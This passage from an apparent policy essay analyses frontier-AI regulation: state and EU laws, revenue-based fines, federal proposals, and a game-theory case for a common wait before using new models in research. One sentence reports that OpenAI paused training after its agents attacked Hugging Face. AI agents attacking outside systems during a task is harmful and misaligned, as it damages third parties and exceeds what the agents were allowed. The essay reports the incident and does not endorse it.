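| After release | Report serious incidents within 15 days | Report serious incidents without undue delay |
| Can officials stop sales? | No | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but allows only 72 hours to report a serious incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left that out. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

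None of the three state laws lets officials stop a release. California's law requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Those rules would still have allowed Anthropic to drop its pause commitment in February 2026.

SSI sells nothing, so it falls below the revenue threshold and avoids the heavier duties, however powerful its models become. A threshold based on compute spending would cover developers funded by investors as well as those funded by sales.

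The EU can order a model off its market, and the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026. But it acts mostly after release, and a developer could still sell elsewhere or keep the model for internal use. The US government has also stopped sales of frontier models, using export controls to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Congress did not design those controls for judging whether a model is safe.

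#### Fines against revenue

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $185 million a day, or $1 million every eight minutes.

The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. Because the limit is based on the previous year, it lags behind the current revenue of a fast-growing company. A fine on Anthropic in 2026 could reach only 3 percent of its 2025 revenue, about $138 million, which equals 18 hours of sales at its recent pace. In 2027 the limit would be at least $1.5 billion if fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's. That is less than a third of the $4.8 billion upper bound on what a month's delay could cost the company.

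Companies have reasons to comply besides fines, since a public violation could scare off business customers or help someone suing the company. But the American fines themselves give companies almost no reason to slow down.

#### Proposals for a federal law

In June 2026 one frontier developer proposed writing the three state laws into federal law and then barring states from adding their own. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls this "reverse federalism". It would spare companies from following several sets of rules, but it could also fix a national standard under which nobody can block a release.

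Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for more, including regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator for each frontier developer. It would let federal law override state law only on the safety functions that the federal law covers. By November, according to Parekh, Amodei wanted federal law to set minimum requirements that states could add to. Congress had passed nothing by early December, and Democrats were due to take control of both houses in January.

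### From an open letter to a plan for Congress

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

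In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz stresses that the letter asked for mechanisms that governments and companies could use later, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. For example, they would need ways to check what a rival is training before an agreement to train less could mean much.

At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

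Amodei's November essay proposed a law with five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
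- Companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- Models that crossed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security could not go into training or use.

Blocking internal training would matter most for a company that doesn't release its best model, since a rule about releases wouldn't apply to that model. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

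On the same day, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which developers would have to prove their safeguards before each new threshold (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

#### How long is the wait, really?

Anthropic has unilaterally adopted a 14-day version of the wait. During the wait, it can use the new model for safety and security work but not for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts to improve itself in earnest, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks.

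The true slowdown would be smaller still, because researchers keep working with the older model. Suppose again that the next model needs six months of research at the old pace and that the new model doubles the pace:

| Wait before using the new model | Time to the next model |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3 months |
| 14 days | about 3¼ months |
| 60 days | 4 months |
| 90 days | 4½ months |

A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen each generation by a third to a half. Over six generations it would add six to nine months, compared with about six weeks for Anthropic's voluntary version. If the new model sped up research more than twofold, every wait would add a longer delay.

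### Why a common wait costs less than waiting alone

Suppose company A finishes a powerful model on 1 March and company B finishes a similar one on 1 April. If both wait 90 days before using their models for research, A starts on 30 May and B on 30 June, so A is delayed but keeps its one-month lead. If only A waits, B starts on 1 April and A falls two months behind.

The money works in the same way. The numbers here are invented. Each company would earn $20 billion of gross profit over the next year if neither waited and nothing went wrong. A wait costs a company $1 billion because its next products arrive later. A company that waits alone also loses $7 billion of business to the other. Finally, each company that skips the wait creates a 2 percent chance of an accident that would cost both companies $100 billion, an expected loss of $2 billion each. The table shows expected profits in billions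 of dollars:

| | B waits | B doesn't wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A waits | A 19, B 19 | A 10, B 25 |
| A doesn't wait | A 25, B 10 | A 16, B 16 |

If B waits, A earns $25 billion by going ahead and $19 billion by waiting. If B goes ahead, A earns $16 billion by also going ahead and $10 billion by waiting. Either way, A earns $6 billion more by going ahead, and so does B. Both therefore go ahead and earn $16 billion each, although they would have earned $19 billion each if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses in its headline.

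The result depends on how much an accident would cost the companies. If each company's expected loss from one skipped wait were below $0.5 billion, both would prefer that neither waited. If it were above $8 billion, each would wait even if the other didn't. OpenAI's pause in training after its agents attacked Hugging Face fits the last case, since the breach showed the company how much an accident could cost. Altman said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

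The table leaves out the harm an accident might do to people outside the two companies. Waiting could therefore be worthwhile for the public even when both companies would earn more by not waiting, and in that case they would never voluntarily agree to wait.

A law could change the choice by taking away the $6 billion gain. The fine would have to exceed $6 billion if officials caught every violation, or $12 billion if they caught half. A $1 million fine would be too small to change the choice. The power to block the next training run could work better, because a company gains little from a head start that it can't use.

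### Objections to a common wait

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to suit itself. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell one family of models, but that developers of the many small custom models businesses use cannot. He is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If testing and audits cost $50 million a year, that is less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue but 10 percent for a company with revenue of $500 million. However, the plan exempts companies well behind the frontier, so it would not cover most custom models. The burden would fall on a newcomer just as it caught up and its models became as risky as the leaders'. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about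 smaller models, especially those that people can download and modify.

A direct agreement between companies could break antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to sell less or hold back better products. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) responds bluntly that developers want the law suspended "so you can form a cartel". The suspicion has an economic basis, because if all the companies waited, each model could earn money for longer. If GPT-5 had been OpenAI's leading product for six months instead of four, with the same monthly profit, its repayment ratio would have risen from 0.4 to 0.6. If Congress imposed the wait, the companies would avoid the legal problem because they would be obeying a rule, not making a deal. The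 rule would still raise their profits if it protected them from competition, so it should leave them free to compete on price.

Enforcement is a harder problem. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. METR has no such power. Evaluators would also have to tell whether researchers were using a new model to improve the next one or just to fix a bug, which can look much the same. They would need records of how the company uses its chips, and someone with the power to act on their reports. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

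Foreign rivals limit how long American companies could wait. According to Parekh, Amodei puts their lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. If each wait of 60 to 90 days delays the next model by 30 to 45 days, a six-month lead would last four to six model generations at Chinese developers' present pace. Those developers might also slow down, since some of them learn from American models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the lead, and would therefore require an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. So far the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of an agreement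 to limit training.

Compute contracts would make a long slowdown harder. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic's first filing lists $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure. During a wait of a few months, the company could still use its chips to serve customers, do safety research or continue its other work with an older model. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both ordered compute on the assumption that revenue will keep growing quickly, and in a slowdown lasting years they would have to find that growth without much better models, among people and businesses that don't yet use the existing ones. OpenAI would be in trouble first, because it already needs new investors to pay its bills. Governments that wanted such a long slowdown would probably have to deal with the contracts too, for example by letting developers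 postpone deliveries without penalty. The cloud companies and their lenders would then bear part of the cost.
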